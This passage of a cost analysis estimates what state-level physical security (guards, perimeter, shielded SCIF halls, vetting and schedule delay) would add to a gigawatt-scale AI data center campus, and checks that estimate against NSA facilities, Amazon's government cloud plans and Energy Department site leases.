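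With these limits in mind, a week of delay costs about $105 million, which is near the low end of the estimate for a year of guards and security planning ($100 million to $200 million). NNSA's yearly budget for protective forces would pay for about a month and a half of delay. A delay of about four months would cost $1.9 billion, as much as a security program at the 5 percent threshold for capital cost.

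Small inconveniences can therefore be expensive. If identity checks and searches at the gate took 15 minutes of every 10-hour shift, the project would lose 500,000 hours of labor, or $50 million at $100 per hour. If the 30-month schedule also slipped by the same 2.5 percent, the delay would cost $340 million. More gates and staggered shifts would be worth the money.

Paying to save time is usually worthwhile too. DCSA's priority service costs an extra $499 per Top Secret case, or about $490,000 for all 987 staff and guards. That is less than the cost of one hour's delay to the whole campus. Delaying construction for 243 days to clear the builders would cost about $3.6 billion, more than three times the supervision estimate.

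### Which security steps can overlap with construction

Accrediting a SCIF typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Stolley and colleagues, and demand for approval under the 2025 rules could make it take longer. If all of that time came after construction, the delay would cost the reference campus $5.4 billion to $8.8 billion, more than the estimated $3.0 billion cost of building to the classified-room standard.

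Much of the process can start earlier. The site security manager writes a construction security plan, and the accrediting official must approve it before the owner awards the construction contract. The official must also approve the final design before building starts. NAVFAC (2022), a presentation by the Navy's construction command, lists other documents for approval, including a checklist for the finished facility and an addendum on TEMPEST.

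| Step | When it can happen | How it could delay opening |
|---|---|---|
| Construction security plan | While the owner arranges land, permits and power | Late approval holds up the contract |
| Security review of the design | During ordinary design work | Late approval or changes hold up construction |
| Vetting of permanent staff | During construction | Only if it starts too late |
| Facility checklist and TEMPEST documents | During construction | Missing records hold up the final decision |
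| Final inspection and shielding tests | As each hall's secure enclosure is finished | Failed tests mean repairs before the hall opens |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data center takes 30 months to begin operating if it waits for a grid connection, or 18 months if it starts on its own power. A 12- to 18-month accreditation fits easily into the 30-month schedule but leaves little or no slack in the 18-month one. Self-certification under the SL5 draft would avoid the government queue, but the company would still have to do the inspections and tests.

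Testing is the hardest step to overlap with other work, because a leak in the shielding may not show up until the walls, doors and pipes are complete. The best time to test each hall is before the racks arrive, while workers can still reach the walls. If one of the eight halls fails and opens two months late, the loss is about $113 million, rising to about $900 million if all eight share the same design fault. Testing a small prototype first would cost much less.

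A late perimeter could cause a similar problem. If the fence and sensors were finished six months late and the campus stayed closed, the delay would cost $3.5 billion, almost six times the price of the perimeter. Doubling the heavy guard force for those six months would cost $76 million in guard pay and equipment. The extra officers could be a reasonable substitute for the fence and sensors if the owner can find them, but only for a short time, as the 2012 break-in at Y-12 showed.

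An owner who plans security from the start can reasonably allow one month of delay for inspections and repairs, which would cost about $450 million, or 1.2 percent of capital cost. An owner who adds security after the design is complete could easily lose a year. Delay reduces the project's value but isn't money spent on protection, so it belongs on a separate line from the construction and guard budgets.

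## Adding up the estimate and checking it against classified data centers

State-level physical protection would cost the reference campus about $3.7 billion to build and $213 million per year to run, beyond what a commercial operator would spend on security anyway. The upfront cost is 9.8 percent of the campus's capital cost. When it is spread over the life of the assets and added to the running cost, the total is 8.3 percent of the campus's annual cost. Other plausible inputs put the upfront cost between 3.4 and 19 percent of capital cost. The true figure is probably in the lower half of that range, based on the few classified projects with itemized security budgets.

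### Low, middle and high cases

The middle case mostly uses the best estimates from the earlier sections. The low case is for an owner who secures less floor area and gets good prices, and the high case uses the top of each range.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | 50 posts | 75 posts | 100 posts |
| Perimeter, 5 miles | $20 million per mile, plus entrances | $100 million per mile, plus entrances | $390 million per mile, with entrances |
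| Drone defense | One system | One system | Two systems and 100 extra interceptors |
| Area built to the SCIF standard | Server rooms | All eight halls | All eight halls, at the Army model's price |
| Background checks | Staff and guards | Staff, guards and 9,000 builders | Staff, guards and 18,000 builders |
| Delay to opening | None | 1 month | 3 months |

The next table gives the costs in millions of 2026 dollars. In cells with two figures, the first is the one-off cost and the second is the yearly cost.

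| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | 38 + 100 a year | 57 + 150 a year | 76 + 200 a year |
| Perimeter and sensors | 200 + 31 a year | 600 + 31 a year | 1,950 + 31 a year |
| Drone defense | 100 | 100 | 210 |
| Buildings | 1,060 | 3,030 | 5,000 |
| Vetting and cleared staff | 5 + 28 a year | 62 + 36 a year | 118 + 45 a year |
| **Total** | **1,403 + 159 a year** | **3,849 + 217 a year** | **7,354 + 276 a year** |
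| Commercial baseline | −120 − 4 a year | −120 − 4 a year | −120 − 4 a year |
| **Security premium** | **1,283 + 155 a year** | **3,729 + 213 a year** | **7,234 + 272 a year** |
| Lost value from delay | 0 | 450 | 1,350 |

The one-off cost of guards is six months' pay and equipment before the campus opens. The $31 million a year for the perimeter is NNSA's average spending per main site on sensors, fences and drone defenses. Construction security, escorts for builders and higher wages for cleared builders are not listed separately because the buildings line already includes supervision of the work.

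The yearly cost of the whole program follows from this formula:

Yearly cost = running costs + capital recovery factor × one-off costs

Epoch AI's factor of 0.13 applies to everything except the drone defenses, which get 0.24. For the middle case, this gives:

$213 million + 0.13 × $3,629 million + 0.24 × $100 million = $709 million

| Measure | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off premium as a share of capital cost ($38 billion) | 3.4% | 9.8% | 19.0% |
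| One-off premium as a share of construction, land and utilities ($12 billion) | 10.7% | 31.1% | 60.3% |
| Yearly premium | $333 million | $709 million | $1,236 million |
| Yearly premium as a share of annual cost ($8.5 billion) | 3.9% | 8.3% | 14.5% |
| Share of capital cost, with delay | 3.4% | 11.0% | 22.6% |
| Share of annual cost, with delay | 3.9% | 9.0% | 16.6% |

The low case is below the 5 percent threshold for a marginal cost on every measure that includes the chips. The high case exceeds the 20 percent threshold for a major cost only if the delay is included in the cost.

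The share of construction cost matters most to a developer who builds the halls and leases them to a tenant that brings its own chips. The developer would have to recover 31 percent more investment through rent, while the tenant's total costs would rise by a much smaller percentage.

The high case requires both the buildings and the perimeter to be expensive. If the two overruns are independent, it is fairer to combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The buildings could cost $1,970 million more than in the middle case and the perimeter $1,350 million more, for a combined overrun of about $2.4 billion. The premium would then be $6.1 billion, or 16 percent of capital cost. The overruns may not be fully independent, since a shortage of builders or a poor contractor would affect both.

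These totals cover only physical protection. RAND's design for highly secure inference sites also includes one-way data links and mathematically verified software, and an owner seeking SL5 would have to budget separately for that kind of work.

### Ranking the inputs

The table below changes one input at a time from the middle case, which includes one month of delay. The middle case costs $768 million per year, or 9.0 percent of the campus's annual cost. Yearly cost is the better measure here because it puts guards and walls on the same scale. The same factor converts the costs of the buildings and the delay to yearly amounts.

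| Input | Range tested | Change in yearly cost | Change in share of annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base for the building factors | Army factors applied to all $12 billion of construction | +$1,950 million to +$3,820 million | +23 to +45 points |
| Delay | 0 to 12 months | −$58 million to +$644 million | −0.7 to +7.6 points |
| Floor area built to the SCIF standard | One hall to all eight | −$345 million to 0 | −4.1 to 0 points |
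| Radio shielding | Racks only, or hall openings at ten times the price | −$169 million to +$176 million | −2.0 to +2.1 points |
| Location | United States or Gulf | 0 to +$230 million | 0 to +2.7 points |
| Perimeter | $20 million to $390 million per mile | −$52 million to +$176 million | −0.6 to +2.1 points |
| Supervision of builders | $380 million to $2.1 billion | −$87 million to +$137 million | −1.0 to +1.6 points |
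| Guards | 50 to 100 posts | −$53 million to +$53 million | −0.6 to +0.6 points |
| Commercial baseline | $120 million to $600 million | −$62 million to 0 | −0.7 to 0 points |
| Vetting | Low to high case | −$15 million to +$16 million | −0.2 to +0.2 points |
| Drone defense | One or two systems | 0 to +$26 million | 0 to +0.3 points |

The first row describes a mistake rather than a real uncertainty, because the Army's factors apply to the price of an office. It still belongs at the top because getting the other inputs right can't correct the resulting error.

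Delay is the largest real uncertainty. Each month of delay adds as much to the annual cost as 29 permanent guard posts. How much delay to expect depends on how fast the owner builds. Epoch AI found that the sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt of total power. An 18-month accreditation that began at groundbreaking would fit easily into the slowest schedule, but it would delay the fastest by six months and add $293 million per year to the middle case. Companies that build quickly therefore lose the most by starting security work late. About eight and a half months of delay would bring the middle case to 20 percent of capital cost.

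Floor area is different because the owner can choose how much of it to secure. If only the server rooms meet the SCIF standard, the one-off premium falls from $3.7 billion to $1.8 billion, or 4.6 percent of capital cost. The yearly premium would be $453 million, or 5.3 percent of annual cost before any delay. Securing a single hall is the only other choice in the table that by itself brings the one-off premium below 5 percent of capital cost.

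Guards rank near the bottom, although they are the most visible part of the program. An owner unsure whether the campus needs 50 posts or 100 can safely choose 100 and focus planning on the shielding design.

The percentages also depend on the campus budget. At Van Nieuwerburgh's $49 billion per gigawatt, the middle premium is 7.6 percent of capital cost instead of 9.8 percent. The premium would be 5.5 percent of annual cost if chips lasted three years and 10.1 percent if they lasted seven.

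### A checklist for other estimates

Six errors account for most of the disagreement that can be resolved by arithmetic alone. The right-hand column shows how each error would change the estimate for the reference campus.

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Wrong base | The Army's factors turn $3 billion of building security into $18 billion to $32 billion if the base includes power and cooling. |
| Yearly cost set against capital cost | A $150 million guard bill looks like 0.4 percent of the campus's cost, but it is 1.8 percent of annual cost. |
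| Mixed price years | The Army's price for a large office is $185 per square foot in 2014 prices and $463 in the newest example. |
| Double-counted guards | NNSA's full security budget includes sensors and clearances, so using it to price 75 posts adds $55 million a year that other lines already cover. |
| Baseline not removed | The premium is too high by $120 million to $600 million. |
| Fixed costs scaled in proportion to size | Embassy prices give $0.2 billion of security per site but $6 billion per 4 million square feet. |

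Comparing one year of guard costs with the whole construction budget usually makes protection look cheaper than it is, as does using old prices. Double counting, a missing baseline and proportional scaling usually make it look more expensive. A wrong base can do either. For instance, taking 5 percent of the full $38 billion as ordinary commercial spending would understate the middle premium by half.

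An estimate can't be checked against this list if it doesn't state its base, its price year and whether the cost recurs. Most announcements of real projects have the same problem.

### The Utah Data Center

The National Security Agency (NSA) built a large data center at Camp Williams, Utah, in the early 2010s. The project is the best available comparison because its budget lists several security items separately. The Pentagon's *FY 2011 Military Construction Program* (2010) puts the cost of the facility, built as a SCIF, at $1,529.5 million for 65 megawatts of computing load.

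That is $23.5 billion per gigawatt. The Turner index rose by roughly 85 percent between 2010 and 2026, so the same construction would cost about $44 billion per gigawatt today. This is more than three and a half times the $12 billion for the reference campus. Most of the computers would cost extra, since the budget lists only $192 million of equipment and utilities from other accounts.

Security accounts for only part of the difference. Attributing all of it to security would put the cost of protection at more than $30 billion per gigawatt, but only five lines in the budget are plainly for security. They add up to $70.5 million, or 5.3 percent of the $1,330 million construction cost before contingency and overhead. Another $111.3 million is for "building enhancements", which include the SCIF construction along with IT features. Counting all of that as security raises the share to 13.7 percent.

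Electrical work was 49 percent of the construction cost. The design called for a dedicated substation for each critical backup power system and for equipment that technicians could repair without shutting anything down. Nextgov's *Army awards $1.2 billion contract for NSA data center in Utah* (2010) lists the site's space as 100,000 square feet for servers and storage, 900,000 for technical support and offices, and 500,000 for support facilities. A commercial campus would have far less office space per server.

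The security line items are more useful separately, each scaled by the quantity it depends on. Perimeter cost scales with length. If the 200-acre Utah site were square, its boundary would be 2.2 miles long, and $26.8 million would come to $12 million per mile, or $22 million in 2026 prices. For Utah's floor area, this report uses the 1 million square feet of server, technical and office space.

| Utah budget line | Cost in 2010 | Scaled by | Reference campus, 2026 prices | Middle case |
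|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter control | $26.8 million | Fence length | $111 million | $500 million |
| Visitor and vehicle control | $18.2 million | Not scaled | $34 million | $100 million |
| Building security | $15.3 million | Floor area | $114 million | In the next line |
| Building enhancements, including the SCIF | $111.3 million | Floor area | $823 million | $1,980 million |
| Construction security | $10.2 million | Construction cost | $92 million | $1,050 million |
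| **Total** | **$181.8 million** | | **$1.2 billion** | **$3.6 billion** |

At Utah's prices, protecting the reference campus would cost about a third as much as in the middle case. Using those prices for these lines and leaving everything else unchanged would reduce the premium to $1.3 billion, or 3.3 percent of capital cost, which is almost the same as in the low case.

Scaling the Utah budget in proportion to megawatts gives a much higher estimate of $2.0 billion per gigawatt for the five plain security lines, or $5.2 billion with the building enhancements. This is the sixth error on the checklist, because a site with 15 times the computing power doesn't need 15 visitor centers.

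Utah's figures may be too low for the reference campus. According to Nextgov, the data center is inside a 28,000-acre National Guard base, so an intruder has to cross military land to reach the fence. The budget predates the 2025 rules on radio shielding and doesn't show how much shielding the design included. NSA also has its own inspectors, police and cleared staff, who are paid from other budgets. The figures are also planned costs, and the perimeter projects at Los Alamos and Y-12 both exceeded theirs.

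The construction budget leaves out running costs as well. Data Center Knowledge's *Utah Cops Get $1M a Year to Park at NSA Data Center* describes a contract under which state troopers provide a "perimeter presence" outside the site. At NNSA's prices, $1 million a year would not pay for even one round-the-clock post, so the troopers can only be an addition to a larger force. The article also mentions reports that power surges destroyed equipment and delayed the opening by a year. If so, an ordinary electrical fault delayed the site far longer than the one month that the middle case allows for security.

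### NSA's buildings at Fort Meade

NSA's *FY 2024 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2023) gives newer prices for two projects at the agency's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. Both projects, an operations building called East Campus Building 4 and a smaller operations and records center, are built entirely to SCIF standards. Each budget has a line for "special costs", meaning clearances for the builders and the time lost to escorts, and another for protection against attack.

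| Project | Floor area | Contract cost | Clearances and escorts | Force protection | Both, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Campus Building 4 | 857,335 sq ft | $685.0 million | $15.4 million | $16.1 million | 4.6% |
| Operations and records center | 339,043 sq ft | $307.6 million | $8.8 million | $23.8 million | 10.6% |

Clearances and escorts make up 2.2 percent of the contract cost for the larger project and 2.9 percent for the smaller one. On $12 billion of construction, those shares would come to $270 million and $340 million, compared with $1.05 billion for supervision in the middle case. At three NSA projects, including Utah with its $92 million, vetting and watching builders cost less than a third as much as estimated here. Using those figures would lower the middle premium to between 7 and 8 percent of capital cost.

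The NSA figures are probably a lower bound. Fort Meade is a guarded base, and the escorts for Building 4 control access to utilities shared with other critical buildings, which may be a smaller job than watching every worker. An owner worried about devices hidden in the structure would have to do more.

Building 4 also gives a price for the SCIF standard itself. The building costs $573 per square foot, excluding parking, special costs and force protection. The Pentagon's example price for an ordinary large office from about the same time is $463 per square foot, or $491 adjusted for Fort Meade's higher local prices. The difference of $82 to $110 per square foot would add up to $330 million to $440 million for 4 million square feet.

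This is close to the $270 million that the middle case includes for stronger walls and roofs. It is far below the $1.3 billion that the Army's model gives for the same unshielded construction, so the model does seem to overstate the cost for large buildings. We can't use this comparison to check the estimate for radio shielding, the most expensive building item in the middle case, because designers finished Building 4's plans in 2021, before the new shielding rules.

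NSA's *FY 2026 Military Construction Project Data* (2025) puts the next building on the campus, East Campus Building 5, at $885 million for a planned 760,000 square feet. That is $1,160 per square foot including parking and site works, 24 percent more than Building 4's $935 on the same basis. The two budgets are two years apart and the designs differ, so the increase does not measure the cost of tighter security.

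### Amazon's government data centers

In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, with construction starting in 2026. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across three kinds of cloud region: Top Secret, Secret, and GovCloud, which handles sensitive but unclassified work.

Dividing the two numbers gives $38.5 billion per gigawatt, about 1 percent more than the reference campus. The figures can't show how the cost of classified data centers compares with that of commercial ones, because Amazon doesn't say whether "compute capacity" means the power drawn by the servers or by the whole site. If it means server power, the plan costs 13 percent less than Epoch AI's commercial estimate from the same month, $44 billion per gigawatt. If it means total power, the plan costs 28 percent more than Epoch's $30 billion.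 The middle premium of 9.8 percent falls well within that range.

Other unknowns make the comparison even weaker:

- "Up to" makes $50 billion a ceiling, and actual spending could be much lower.
- There is no split between the three regions, so most of the capacity could be unclassified.
- Some of the chips will be Amazon's own Trainium processors, which may cost the company less than Nvidia's.
- The announcement has no line for security.

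The plan is better evidence against very high estimates. If the chips cost $26 billion per gigawatt, as they do at the reference campus, $12.5 billion is left for buildings, power, cooling and security together. A building premium of $18 billion or more would not fit within that unless very little of the capacity is classified or the chips are far cheaper than usual.

Amazon has run a Top Secret cloud region, cut off from outside networks, since 2014, so it already has cleared staff, approved designs and a working relationship with government inspectors. An AI company building its first protected campus would have to pay to develop all of these, and accreditation would probably take longer.

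### AI data centers on Energy Department land

The Energy Department is leasing parts of its old nuclear sites to data center developers. Some of the sites already have fences and armed officers, so leasing there could in principle be a cheap way to get protection, but the published terms offer much less.

The most detailed ones are for Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) offered about 245 acres in two areas, both with "no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions". One lies outside the fence of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A lease covers only the land, so it does not include guards, and any utilities or other services from the government are subject to negotiation.

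The developer has to follow the department's security requirements during construction and pay for a government-approved type of fence. The cost is unclear because the terms would allow anything from a boundary marker to a nuclear-grade perimeter. A state highway divides the first area into parcels of 73 and 22 acres. If each parcel were square, the two would need 2.1 miles of fence, 36 percent more than a single square of the same total area. At $20 million to $100 million per mile, the fence would cost between $42 million and $209 million, excluding entrances.

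The strictest terms concern ownership. Only American companies with majority domestic ownership may bid, and they must disclose their foreign connections. The department reviews each bidder for foreign influence, monitors the project for the life of the lease, and can demand that a particular person or company leave the project. These checks would catch some of the same risks as private vetting, at little cost to the developer, but they don't cover what a technician carries out of the building.

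Some of the terms would make state-level protection harder. The government keeps the right to enter the property without notice in an emergency, but the SL5 draft requires an escort for everyone without the highest clearance. The second area includes the footprint of K-25, a wartime uranium enrichment plant that is now part of a national historical park. A public viewing platform overlooks it, and the department presumed that a new building there would need to "draw attention" to the old plant's scale. Attracting visitors would make it harder for an owner to keep strangers and their radio receivers away from the servers.

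Oak Ridge may not get a data center soon. The Department of Energy is not accepting the proposals it requested and has turned to sites in Kentucky and Ohio, according to Pounds's August 2026 article, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

The Kentucky project is at Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a privately funded investment of more than $100 billion in a 1.8-gigawatt campus, due for completion in 2031. That is at least $56 billion per gigawatt, almost 50% more than the reference campus. But the plans also include 2 gigawatts of gas power and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. If gas plants cost $2.5 billion per gigawatt and batteries $1 billion, these would cost $7.6 billion in total, leaving about $51 billion per gigawatt for the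 campus. That is within the range of the higher commercial estimates, so we can't tell from the price how much would be spent on security.

Existing protection at Paducah wouldn't help much either. The department's 2027 security request for the whole site is $18.4 million. If all of it went to guards, it would fund about nine round-the-clock posts at $2 million each, while even the low case requires 50.

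Savannah River in South Carolina is the more interesting site because its $228 million security budget is the largest in the nuclear weapons complex. In July 2026, NNSA (2026) chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease there for a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of its own power generation. The announcement gives no price, and any lease still depends on safety and security evaluations. If the final terms let the developer pay for a share of the site's armed force, they would give the first public price for government guards at an AI campus of this size. Sharing the force would save only a modest amount, because guards account for $150 million of the $709 million yearly premium in the middle case, and the developer would still have to build and shield the halls.
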